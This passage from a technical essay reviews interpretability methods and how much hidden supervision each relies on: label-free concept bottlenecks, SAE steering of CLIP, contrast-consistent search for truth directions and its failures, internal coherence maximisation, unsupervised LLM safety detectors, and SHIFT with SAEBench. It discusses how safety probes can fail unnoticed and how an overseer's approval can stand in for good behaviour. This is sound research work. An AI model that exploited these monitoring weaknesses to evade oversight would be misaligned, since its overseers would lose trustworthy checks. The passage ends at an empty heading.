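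In the original models, people had to annotate training images with the concepts. Later "label-free" versions don't need these annotations. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) explains that they get concepts relevant to the classes from a language model such as GPT-3, then use CLIP to connect the concepts to images. Their supervision comes from the class names, the language model's text and the captions in CLIP's training data. Rao and colleagues warn that some of the proposed concepts aren't visual, and that it is unclear whether the image model can detect them all.

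Their own model, DN-CBM, reverses the order by finding concepts before naming them. They train an SAE on CLIP's activations for a large set of images. They then compare each latent's decoder vector with the CLIP text embeddings of 20,000 common English words, and name the latent after the word whose embedding is closest in direction. For each classification task, they use class labels to train a linear classifier on the same latents.

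| Accuracy (%), CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | 73.3 | 53.4 |
| LF-CBM (concepts from class names) | 67.5 | 49.0 |
| CDM (concepts chosen for the task) | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| DN-CBM | 72.9 | 53.5 |

DN-CBM comes close to the linear probe's accuracy, but this is weak evidence that its concepts are meaningful. Suppose a label-free model scores concepts by c = Vx, where x is the activation and each row of V is the direction for one name. If V has as many independent directions as x has entries, the scores determine x exactly, and a linear classifier on c can match any linear classifier on x. For x = (4, 3), two nonsense concepts with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) score 7 and 1, and half their sum is 4, the first entry of x. Random directions with arbitrary names would therefore reach the same accuracy. Limiting each class to a few concepts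 weakens this argument, and an SAE's scores are not exactly linear in x, but accuracy alone still can't validate the names.

The names given to latents need to be tested separately. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the names of two bridge latents changed to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively. Human raters found the latents more consistent than CLIP's own neurons and their names more accurate, but some latents with poorly matching names had no consistent meaning.

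In another test, Rao and colleagues used the concept names to change a classifier's behaviour. They trained a bird classifier on photographs where land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised accuracy on a test set without this pattern from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing those concepts lowered it to 60.8%. Choosing concepts by arbitrary names would be unlikely to produce this contrast. Sorting the concepts into bird and background added further supervision, though it took much less work than labelling photographs.

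### Steering images without labels

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use an SAE to improve CLIP's zero-shot classification, which assigns an image to the class whose name has the most similar embedding. Their method, VS2, multiplies the image's active latents by a constant γ, decodes the change into a steering vector, and adds λ times this vector to the embedding x. It then restores the embedding's original length. Before that last step, the result is

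x + α(x̂ − b), with α = λ(γ − 1)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and b is its offset, roughly the average embedding. VS2 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 63.96% to 68.08%.

If the reconstruction is perfect, x̂ equals x and the formula becomes x + α(x − b), which pushes the embedding away from the average whatever the individual latents are. Chatzoudis and colleagues derive this to explain why the method works. It also means that a dictionary of meaningless directions would steer just as well if it reconstructed the embeddings perfectly. The gain is therefore evidence that pushing away from the average helps, but only weak evidence that the latents are useful concepts.

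They also tested a version that steers using the true labels of an image's nearest neighbours, to estimate the possible gain from choosing latents better. It gained 21.44 points on CIFAR-100. Steering with the same labels in CLIP's ordinary embedding space, without an SAE, gained 20.16, so the labels account for nearly all of the improvement. On Tiny-ImageNet, the version without an SAE did better.

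### Adding the user's concepts to an SAE

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, first measured the shortcomings of an unsupervised dictionary. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. An automatic tool named each latent by comparing its activity across images with CLIP's scores for a list of concepts. The latent's interpretability score was the quality of this match. Its steerability score measured whether activating it made a vision-language model use that name when describing a blank image.

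Of the latents, 38.7% scored above average on interpretability, 43.9% on steerability and 18.84% on both. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both. So latents that match a concept well are hardly more likely than others to steer the model towards it, much as Arad and colleagues found in language models.

The latents' names covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. Each latent gets only its best-matching name, so a word may be missing because a near-synonym matched better, and many common words don't describe anything visible. Even so, a user can't count on finding a latent for a particular concept.

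The CB-SAE discards the latents with the lowest combined scores, keeps 30,000, and adds one unit for each requested concept that is missing. The new units are trained to match CLIP's scores for those concepts, to help reconstruct the activation, and to remain readable after reconstruction. Because CLIP provides the labels, the user only needs to supply a list of words.

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains over the original SAE of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three downstream models. Most of these gains come from discarding latents. For the main model, the vision-language model LLaVA, average interpretability rises from 0.154 to 0.244, but the retained latents alone average 0.238. On steerability, the retained latents score slightly higher (0.263) than the full CB-SAE (0.261). The discarded latents are those that score worst on nearly the same measures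 later used to evaluate the dictionary, so removing them is bound to raise its average.

The added units have the highest interpretability, at 0.323, and supply concepts the user asked for. However, a smaller CLIP model provided their training labels and a larger one graded the units, so mistakes the two models share would not lower the grade.

### Training the dictionary on class labels

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, use human labels throughout training. Alongside an SAE with 16,384 latents, they learn a matrix M whose entry M_ic says how strongly latent i belongs to class c. In simplified form, an image's score for a class is

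s_c = (1/k) Σ M_ic (over the k active latents)

If an image activates four latents and M assigns three of them fully to "zebra" and the fourth not at all, the image's zebra score is 0.75. Training adjusts both M and the encoder, rewarding good reconstruction and a high score for the correct class relative to the others. A limit on the total of M prevents it from assigning every latent to every class.

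The experiments used CLIP embeddings of ImageNet for training and included a control with randomly shuffled class labels. The class matrices for the ordinary SAEs in the table were computed after training, also from labelled images. The editing test measures whether removing a class's most relevant latents disrupts a probe for that class without disrupting other probes.

| | Variance reconstructed | Classification accuracy | Editing, 20 latents | Editing, 600 latents |
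|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| Standard SAE | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.082 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE Hard (simpler gradient) | 0.910 | 0.789 | 0.064 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.001 | 0.453 | 0.052 |

Another variant reached an accuracy of 0.799. This is an ordinary supervised result, because the variant was trained with labels for the same classes it was tested on. The standard SAE reached 0.760 with labels added after training, so much of this accuracy is possible without using labels during training.

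The shuffled-label dictionary couldn't classify, but it had the best score when the edit removed 20 latents. Stępień and colleagues attribute this to the size of the edit, because a ClasSAE trained on true labels spreads each class over more latents and needs more of them removed. The results for 600 latents support this explanation. The shuffled-label dictionary also scores almost the same as the unsupervised BatchTopK SAE on every measure in the table, so the shuffled labels probably had little effect on its latents. A researcher who ran only the 20-latent test would have concluded that shuffled labels work better than true ones.

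### Concepts proposed from unlabelled images

Class labels are no help when nobody yet knows what the classes are. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to propose concepts for such images. The model writes several descriptions of each image, and a frozen CLIP model scores how well a description c picks out its own image x from a batch:

R(c, x) = log [ exp(sim(c, x)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(c, x′)/τ) ]

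The sum runs over all images x′ in the batch, sim is the similarity of the CLIP embeddings and τ is a constant. Suppose the description "black and white stripes" has an exponential of 8 for the source image and 1 for each of two other images. Its score is log(8/10) = −0.22. If "an animal outdoors" has an exponential of 3 for all three images, its score is log(3/9) = −1.10. Training then makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the first, and the cycle repeats for ten rounds.

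Xiang and colleagues trained the model on unlabelled nature photographs and tested it on eight datasets, including galaxies, faces and medical scans. To classify an image, they computed its CLIP similarity to every concept in a fixed bank, then used class labels to train a logistic regression on these similarities. This beat the best of four earlier concept-based methods by 7.37 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.47 points on gravitational-wave data to 12.97 on galaxies. The average gain over the same pipeline before preference training was about 14.6 points.

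The concepts were proposed without target labels, but both pretrained models had learned from human language, and Lao would want that disclosed. The objection about nonsense concepts also applies to the accuracy figures, because a large and varied enough bank of arbitrary sentences could preserve most of the information in CLIP's embedding. A random bank of the same size would be a useful control. A separate human test gives better evidence that the descriptions improved. Ten volunteers compared descriptions of 39 images and preferred the trained model's over the untrained model's 96.41% of the time.

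Xiang and colleagues also applied the model to photographs of skin lesions, where coloured calibration patches appear with benign lesions and can mislead a classifier. The model proposed concepts such as "orange circular marker" without any mention of patches. Adding a patch to a malignant image produced an error rate of 74.9%, which fell to 59.9% after the researchers removed the training images that matched these concepts and retrained the classifier. However, they used labels that marked the images with patches to decide which groups of concepts to filter on.

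## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth directions without truth labels

A probe trained to detect truth may instead learn what its labellers believe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) tried to avoid this by searching a model's activations for truth without truth labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

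### From statement pairs to a direction

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" CCS has five steps.

1. Attach each answer to the question, giving a contrast pair: x⁺ ends in "Yes" and x⁻ in "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the last token's activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
3. Normalise the two groups separately, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation μ⁺ from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation μ⁻ from every "No" activation.
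4. Train a linear probe p, which turns a normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

5. Answer a new question with ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], where a value above 0.5 means "yes".

Normalisation is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the word "Yes". Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and the second is 4 after "Yes" and 0 after "No". A question whose answer is yes gives the pair (1, 4) and (−1, 0), and one whose answer is no gives (−1, 4) and (1, 0). With equal numbers of each, the "Yes" activations average (0, 4) and the "No" activations average (0, 0). Subtracting each group's average from its activations leaves only the entry for truth. If every answer were yes, the averages would be (1, 4) and (−1, 0), and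 subtracting them would remove truth as well.

The first term of the loss penalizes inconsistency and the second penalizes low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Both terms are needed, because answering 0.5 to everything makes the first term zero and answering 0 to everything makes the second term zero.

### Better than asking, worse than labels

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages below cover five models and exclude a sixth, which had already been trained on nine of the datasets.

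| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot prompting | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

Zero-shot prompting means asking the model a question without giving it solved examples. Calibration moves the cut-off so that each answer gets half of the predictions. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by 4 points, about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised probe.

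CCS also found information that the models' outputs did not convey. When Burns and colleagues put absurd wrong answers before the questions, the calibrated accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models mostly withstood the prefix, and a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the wrong answers may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. On product reviews, with a model whose outputs were not very informative, CCS reached 93.7%, against 71.6% for a method that read the outputs. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others with different answer words, so it had not just learned which word was usually right.

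### Other features satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that nothing in the loss singles out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, and let

p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. So the probe reaches the lowest possible loss while answering "yes" to every long question and "no" to every short one.

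Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Start with any probe and any target pattern of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the pattern, replace both of its probabilities p with 1 − p. The new probe produces the target pattern at the same loss. (The proof uses a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.)

The theorems establish that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. As with the disentanglement theorem, the outcome depends on assumptions outside the objective. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features CCS finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model.

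In the first, they ended each film-review prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the review's sentiment fell to 50%. Many CCS probes instead predicted the inserted word perfectly, and probes that differed only in their random starting weights could learn different features. Both texts in a pair contain the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would violate consistency. The activations must therefore have represented some combination of the word and the answer, which CCS found.

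In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected whether the two sentiment words matched, rather than a representation of Alice's belief.

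A third experiment removed the matching words. Alice answered sample questions about the topics of texts, but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. These probes remained accurate on other topics, so they had learned the task. Supervised logistic regression worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answers were still available in the activations.

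### The pairs do most of the work

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method without the CCS loss. It subtracts one normalised activation in each pair from the other and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that much of CCS's performance therefore seems to come from contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning.

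This happens because both texts contain the same film review, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels much of what they encode about the review's plot and length. What remains depends on the attached answer. If truth is the largest remaining difference, PCA finds it without enforcing consistency.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the individual predictions of CCS and PCA. Two unrelated methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case the researchers tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than unrelated methods with their accuracies would. Both methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the pairs.

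### Counting the remaining supervision

A person has to write the template for the pairs. Ending a review with "positive" or "negative" directs the search towards sentiment without labelling any particular review, and zero-shot prompting needs the same information. Choosing between templates by accuracy does use labels, and the choice can matter a lot. When Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable templates with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the default gave the worst accuracy. Picking the best of the three uses at most 1.6 bits of label information.

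The choice of layer raises the same issue. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default. For models with both an encoder and a decoder, they used the unsupervised loss to choose between the two. They did use labels to balance the two answers in each dataset, and both normalisation and the calibrated baseline benefit from that balance.

The loss also doesn't specify which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. This barely raises the score of a useless probe, which would average about 52% on 400 questions instead of 50%. But a user without labels could read every answer backwards. If a probe is 71% accurate when its sides are labelled correctly, a user with nine labelled questions would choose the correct labelling about 91% of the time.

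Burns and colleagues suggest a way to do without even these labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. Whichever side this combined statement falls on is the false side. They suggest this could work in principle, but it requires that the model handle "and" correctly and that the probe has already found truth.

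### Could a better search find truth?

Burns argued in 2022 that a model probably contains few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so adding more consistency rules would not exclude them. Even if the list were short, researchers would need questions on which the candidate features disagree and someone knows the right answer.

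*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes changing the normalisation. Normalisation removes the most salient difference, the answer word, but the next most salient one may not be knowledge. The paper therefore clusters the pairs and normalises each cluster separately. This could remove a feature like "Banana" that splits the data into groups, but it provides no general way to recognise truth among the remaining features.

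Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a group that includes Burns, add a requirement beyond consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), works with the model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from the others. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42, but at 0.6 it is −2.04. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between predictability and contradictions. Counting contradictions guards against marking everything "true", which would also make the labels easy to predict.

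The search usually starts with eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, assigns the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls, which helps it escape a bad start. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels.

| Accuracy (%) | Reference labels | ICM | CCS |
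|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 65.5 (single human labels) | 68.0 | 53.0 |

These CCS scores come from the layer and direction with the highest accuracy. Choosing them this way used labels and favoured CCS, but ICM still scored higher. Wen and colleagues also trained on reference labels with enough random errors to match ICM's accuracy, and these did worse than ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better.

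ICM does not leave open which statements are the true ones, because its labels are the words "true" and "false", whose meaning the model learned from human writing. ICM also depends on the task description, since it can find only a concept that the model already associates with that description. When Wen and colleagues arbitrarily preferred poems that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) accordingly calls the search itself unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

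Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues, but Alice's opinions could be mutually predictable too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and a relative of ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly gives a model its own answers as solved examples. They used labels to choose the probes' layer, based on CCS performance on the unmodified maths problems, and the probes' direction, based on AUROC.

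Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, Canavan and colleagues asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method's answers matched political leaning more closely than correctness. Combining many PCA directions avoided this error in that experiment, but no combination solved the problem reliably.

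Unbalanced training data also caused problems. CCS and PCA did worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, as the arithmetic of normalisation suggests. When trained only on incorrect ones, they did as well as before or better, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising. In a test on malicious computer commands, no method whose training set was at least 99% safe got an AUROC above 0.75. These tests did not include ICM, so they count more against the general hope for unsupervised elicitation than against ICM itself.

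### Learning only from safe data

Data that are almost all safe suit a different approach, called anomaly detection, which learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags whatever is unusual. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply it to SAE latents. Their simpler detector groups the latent values of safe examples into clusters with k-means and keeps only the latents that are active most often. It then scores a new example by its distance from the nearest cluster centre μ:

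s(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ| (over the latents kept)

If two kept latents have the values 5 and 0 and the centre is (4, 1), the score is 2. An input that scores above a chosen threshold counts as unsafe. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. The table gives the mean AUROC over five models.

| Detector | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD, an existing clustering method | Activations | 0.692 |
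| CVDD | SAE latents | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | Activations | 0.903 |
| Simpler new detector | SAE latents | 0.904 |
| New detector with learned masks | SAE latents | 0.909 |

Moving CVDD to SAE latents raised its AUROC by 0.114, but the change also replaced CVDD's own training, so the SAE may not account for all of the gain. Two standard statistical methods did much better without an SAE, and the best new detector beat the Gaussian mixture by only 0.006. A supervised probe averaged 0.986. CVDD's gain shows that SAE latents can substantially improve a weak detector, but it doesn't show that good detection requires them.

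The detectors learn without unsafe examples, which is useful when new kinds of attack keep appearing, but they are not label-free. A "safe" label is a target label, because safety is the concept under test. The roughly 206,000 training examples for each model included the safe portions of the evaluation benchmarks, which someone had to separate from the unsafe portions. Using general instruction data requires a weaker judgement, that a whole source is safe. Both judgements supply information about safety, unlike the photographic habits that Lao describes.

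The choice of safe data also determines what counts as unusual. When Chen and colleagues added harmless texts from two unfamiliar sources to the test, the simpler detector's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. On three models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank safe texts above unsafe ones. They corrected this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. The two new detectors then had AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.990. They needed labels to distinguish unsafe texts from unfamiliar harmless ones, much as CCS needs one bit to distinguish true from false.

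### What accuracy without labels leaves undetermined

CCS fit its direction without using the answers, so ordinary supervised learning can't explain its accuracy. The result shows that, with suitable pairs, a difference related to truth is often prominent enough in the models to find without labels. The supervised probe's higher score doesn't show this, because a supervised probe can also pick out a faint difference.

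However, a direction's prominence doesn't show which concept it represents. On most benchmark questions, the truth, popular opinion and the view of a well-informed character are the same, so a direction for any of them would score about the same. As with any probe, a high score also doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method could fail unnoticed on tasks beyond human ability, where nobody can supply the answers.

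## Removing a spurious cue without labels that identify it

When the true answer to every question is also the popular one, labels can't be used to distinguish a detector of true answers from a detector of popular ones. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a small task with this defect. Its training data contain a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts every label but isn't what the user wants the classifier to learn.

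### Male professors and female nurses

The texts are professional biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that gives each person's profession and gender. The classifier has to predict the profession. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Marks and colleagues averaged the activations of Pythia-70M over each biography and trained a linear probe on the result. On the training set, "professor or nurse" and "man or woman" are the same labels, so every loss function gives the two rules the same score. On the test set they come apart. Let P be the share of test biographies on which the probe's answer matches the profession, and G the share on which it matches the gender, counting "professor" as "man". A probe that used only gender would have P = 50% and G = 100%, and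 an ideal one would have the reverse. Since the four groups are equally large, the accuracy on male nurses and female professors together is

P − G + 50%

The trained probe had P = 61.9% and G = 87.4%, so it was right about only 24.5% of the people who broke the pattern.

### Deleting what a reader judges irrelevant

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) edits this classifier in four steps.

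1. Find the SAE latents on which the classifier relies. Estimate from gradients, much as SAGE does for connections between attention heads, how much the classifier's loss would rise if each latent were zero, and keep the latents whose average effect passes a threshold.
2. Have a person read each remaining latent, by looking at texts that activate it and at the words whose probability changes when it is removed, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
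3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies with those latents still at zero.

The first step left 67 latents, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a latent that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

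| | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Probe on 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
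| Oracle (trained on balanced labels) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the oracle's overall accuracy. Gender still predicted every label during retraining, so the probe would have relied on gender again if it had been easy to decode from the edited activations. Instead, the probe's gender accuracy fell, which suggests that the deletions removed most of the usable information about gender.

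The dictionary seems to matter too. Raters gave the most influential latents in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Using balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove still worked much worse than SHIFT. However, removing 55 neurons may be a much smaller edit than removing 55 latents. In a separate grammar task, it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of it.

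### Sixty-seven verdicts

The improvement came from something other than the labelled biographies, so the premise that any supervised learner with the same labels could do as well does not hold here. The original probe had the same labels and got 61.9%, and those labels would have given a more flexible learner no more basis for using profession rather than gender.

The person in step two is an obvious possible source of supervision. Judging that a latent is about gender, and that gender is irrelevant, brings in information about the task from outside the model. This judgment isn't a target label, because it doesn't mark an example, but it serves a similar purpose. Sixty-seven yes-or-no judgments carry at most 67 bits of information, or about 45 given that 82% of the answers are the same.

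For the same number of judgements, a person could label the professions of 67 biographies from the balanced set, about 33 of which would describe male nurses or female professors. A single such label contradicts the rule "men are professors, women are nurses". A probe with hundreds of weights would need more than one, but perhaps not 67. The fair comparison is to train a probe on the biased biographies plus a growing number of balanced ones, and plot its accuracy against the number of balanced labels. If accuracy passed 88.5% before 67 labels, SHIFT without retraining would take more human effort than labelling, especially since interpreting a latent probably takes longer than reading a biography.

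The keyword probe represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 words that Marks and colleagues chose, such as "hospital", "clinic", "tenure" and "dissertation". Writing this list takes a few minutes, yet the probe closed about 69% of the gap between the original probe and the oracle, compared with 86% for SHIFT without retraining.

Sometimes nobody can supply the balanced examples. Marks and colleagues mention tasks in which each class comes from a different data source. They also mention the worry that, when people train a model by rating its behaviour, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may predict the ratings equally well. In such cases, no available labels separate the intended cue from the spurious one, but a person can still read latents.

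Unlike labels on biographies, the verdicts also depend on the dictionary, because they help only if a latent's apparent meaning matches what it contributes to the classifier. If the descriptions had been wrong, deleting 55 latents would have left the gender cue in place or destroyed the profession signal. SHIFT's success is therefore some evidence that the descriptions were right, which a high detection score for a labelled probe could not provide. It is weaker evidence that someone reading them would spot an unexpected cue, because Marks and colleagues had built the dataset and knew what to look for.

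### A list of words does as well

Many of the 67 latents detect gendered pronouns or names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later forum post, argues that the task is too simple to validate the method, because an SAE whose latents responded only to particular tokens would do well on it. Someone allowed to use the same human judgement can match SHIFT without an SAE by deleting the gendered words from the biographies. The post treats this as a fault in the dataset rather than in SHIFT.

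Despite this baseline, *Sparse Feature Circuits* shows that deleting latents can remove a cue thoroughly enough to change how a classifier generalises, which was not guaranteed. But another post, *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, asks researchers to find applications where their methods beat other baselines "in a fair fight", and SHIFT has not done this on Bias in Bios. It beat a probe with the same labels, but a person who knows about the cue can remove it with a list of words. A harder test would use a cue that isn't tied to particular words, such as a writer's tone.

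### How SAEBench brought the labels back

SHIFT is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs if a person has to read the latents of each. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a family of evaluations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark run on more than 200 SAEs, then included two automated measures based on SHIFT.

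The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with the same kind of biased classifier. It covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue. A probe trained to predict the cue replaces the human reader. SCR ranks the latents by how much they contribute to this probe, sets the top ones to zero (20 in the main results), and measures how far the biased classifier recovers:

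SCR = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A is the accuracy for the intended concept on balanced data, and the oracle is a probe trained directly on that concept. With the accuracies from the original SHIFT experiment, the score would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

SHIFT was interesting because it didn't need labels that identify the spurious cue, but this automated version does. Gender and profession coincide in the biased biographies, so a gender probe trained on them would learn from the same labels as the profession probe. Picking out the gender latents requires gender labels on biographies where the two differ. Someone with those labels could fit a gender direction and project it out of the activations, as in amnesic probing, without an SAE. SCR therefore uses labels to grade SAEs, and a good score is not evidence that an SAE can remove a cue without them. Karvonen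 and colleagues chose the probe to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge, and checked that people and a language model found the selected latents relevant. They also acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets without a spurious cue. It trains one probe for each class, such as accountant, architect and dentist, and uses labels to select the latents that matter most to each. Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij its accuracy after deleting the latents selected for class i. Written so that a higher score is better,

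TPP = mean of (A_j − A_ij) where i = j, minus mean of (A_j − A_ij) where i ≠ j

If deleting each class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 0.25 and of the other probes by 0.02, the score is the difference, 0.23. An SAE that mixed accountants and architects in the same latents would score lower, because deleting those latents would lower the accuracy of both probes.

On Gemma-2-2B, most SAE designs did worse on SCR as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, even though their reconstructions improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept among more latents, so deleting a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. But the decline remained when they varied that number. Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, generally improved with size.

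Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores between models. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B had higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model, although the finished model's SAEs had higher SCR scores. They explain that probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

### Logistic regression finds the cues too

SAEs might still help discover a spurious cue even if other methods can remove it. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose SAE probes gave no average advantage on 113 tasks, tried this with a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. It could separate them because the ChatGPT texts in this dataset happened to end in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

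Nobody planned this cue, so it was a better test of discovery than Bias in Bios. But Kantamneni and colleagues could have found it without an SAE. When they ran the ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression was also enough to expose the faulty labels in CoLA.

An SAE has an advantage when a classifier uses several cues at once. Logistic regression gives a single direction, so the texts that activate it most may show only the strongest cue. An SAE can split that direction into parts that a person can inspect and delete separately. Existing software can also look up what a latent responds to.

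Kantamneni and colleagues tested such deletions in a small experiment similar to SHIFT, with OpenAI's o1 model in place of the human reader. For each of three tasks on which SAE probes transferred badly to altered texts, o1 ranked eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions. o1 was told how the test texts would differ, so it had more help than SHIFT's reader. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but in the third the probe appeared to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in texts, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. Some relevant latents, such as the "living room" latent, also did not carry over to the altered texts.

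### Blocking features during fine-tuning

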